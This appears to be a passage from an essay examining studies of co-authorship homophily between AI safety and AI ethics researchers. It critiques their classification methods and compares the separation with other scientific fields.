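It is too early to say that AI safety and AI ethics have followed the same path. Roytburg and Miller combined all the papers in their sample from 2020 to 2025 into one network, so their homophily figure cannot show whether the authors moved closer together or further apart over that period. The studies also define safety research differently, and many of the people in one study are probably missing from the other.

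### How the methods help to create the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned papers to a field by where they came from, so an Anthropic study of stereotypes counts as safety and a paper on human extinction at AIES counts as ethics. This method can exaggerate the divide, because people who write for the same conference pick up its vocabulary. It can also exaggerate the overlap, since some of the ethics papers that fitted safety categories may have been safety papers published at an ethics conference.

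Keywords can also misclassify research. Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" on the ethics list, although it is also a large part of AI safety. "Interpretability" is a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term, so two people who study the same question can end up on opposite sides. Pugh and colleagues found a clear example in biology, where ecologists mostly say "individual-based model" and cancer researchers say "agent-based model" for the same technique.

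Roytburg and Miller's language model labeled each paper as safety or ethics, so they could recalculate homophily using those labels instead of the keyword scores. If the result changed a lot, the divide would be partly a difference in vocabulary.

Both studies omit posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the AI safety community has done much of its thinking. Including these posts might make the fields look less alike, because the essays that deal with superintelligence in the abstract are probably further from AI ethics than the average conference paper. It might also reveal discussions between researchers in the two fields that never led to a paper.

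One person coded the papers by hand. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took precautions, such as putting the papers in random order and showing the coder only titles and abstracts, but without a second coder nobody knows how often another reader would have chosen the same categories. Deciding whether a paper on fairness under changing data belongs to a safety category takes judgement, and someone who hopes to find shared problems may be quicker to see them.

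A more basic limitation is that neither study measures membership of the AI safety community. Most recent safety papers have no traceable link to that community, so many of Roytburg and Miller's "safety" authors may never have thought of themselves as members. If so, a collective identity as members cannot explain their separation from AI ethics researchers.

### Is the separation unusual?

Scientists in most fields work mainly with people who study similar things. *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Co-Authorship Networks at Multiple Scales* reports that even in interdisciplinary research, people prefer co-authors whose mix of fields is similar to their own. The separation between AI safety and AI ethics needs a special explanation only if it is greater than specialisation alone would produce.

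Other fields vary widely in how separate they are. Pugh and colleagues found that 91% of authors with at least two articles in ecology, epidemiology or oncology had published in only one of the three, although ecologists and cancer researchers have no obvious reason to avoid each other. *Taking Census of Physics* (Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues, 2019) found that only 37% of physicists worked in a single subfield. In Roytburg and Miller's network, 49% of authors were pure safety or pure ethics, which is between those two figures.

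These percentages are only roughly comparable. One incidental keyword is enough to classify an AI researcher as mixed, whereas Pugh and colleagues assigned each article to one subfield, and Battiston and colleagues counted physicists in a subfield only if they published there more than the average physicist did. Newman's coefficient for safety and ethics, 0.66, is also hard to compare with the similar index for citations in *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (2012), which ranges from 0.00 to 0.67 across ten classes of papers. The 0.66 would be near the top of that range, but an index based on co-authorship should be higher anyway, because people cite strangers much more readily than they write papers with them.

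A fair test would apply one method to many pairs of subfields at the same conferences, such as fairness and privacy, or robustness and reinforcement learning. Researchers could classify every paper by its main topic, calculate homophily for each pair, and then shuffle the topics among papers from the same year while leaving the authors attached to their papers. This kind of shuffle, which Pugh and colleagues used, would include the effect of shared papers in the baseline. Roytburg and Miller's tests did not do this.

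The test should also account for where people work. In *Community Structure and Patterns of Scientific Collaboration in Business and Management*, Evans, Lambiotte and Panzarasa (2010) studied British business researchers and found only partial support for the idea that people collaborate within their specialty. They found much stronger evidence that people collaborate within their own institution or with others nearby. Because AI safety is so concentrated in a few places, geography may explain some of the separation between its researchers and those in AI ethics.

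If safety and ethics are no further above their baseline than most other pairs, ordinary specialisation would be enough to explain the separation. If they are well above it, even among people at the same university or company, mutual dislike or deliberate exclusion would become more likely. A rise in the yearly homophily figures after the open letters of 2023, with no similar rise in other pairs, would suggest that the public dispute had changed whom people were willing to work with.
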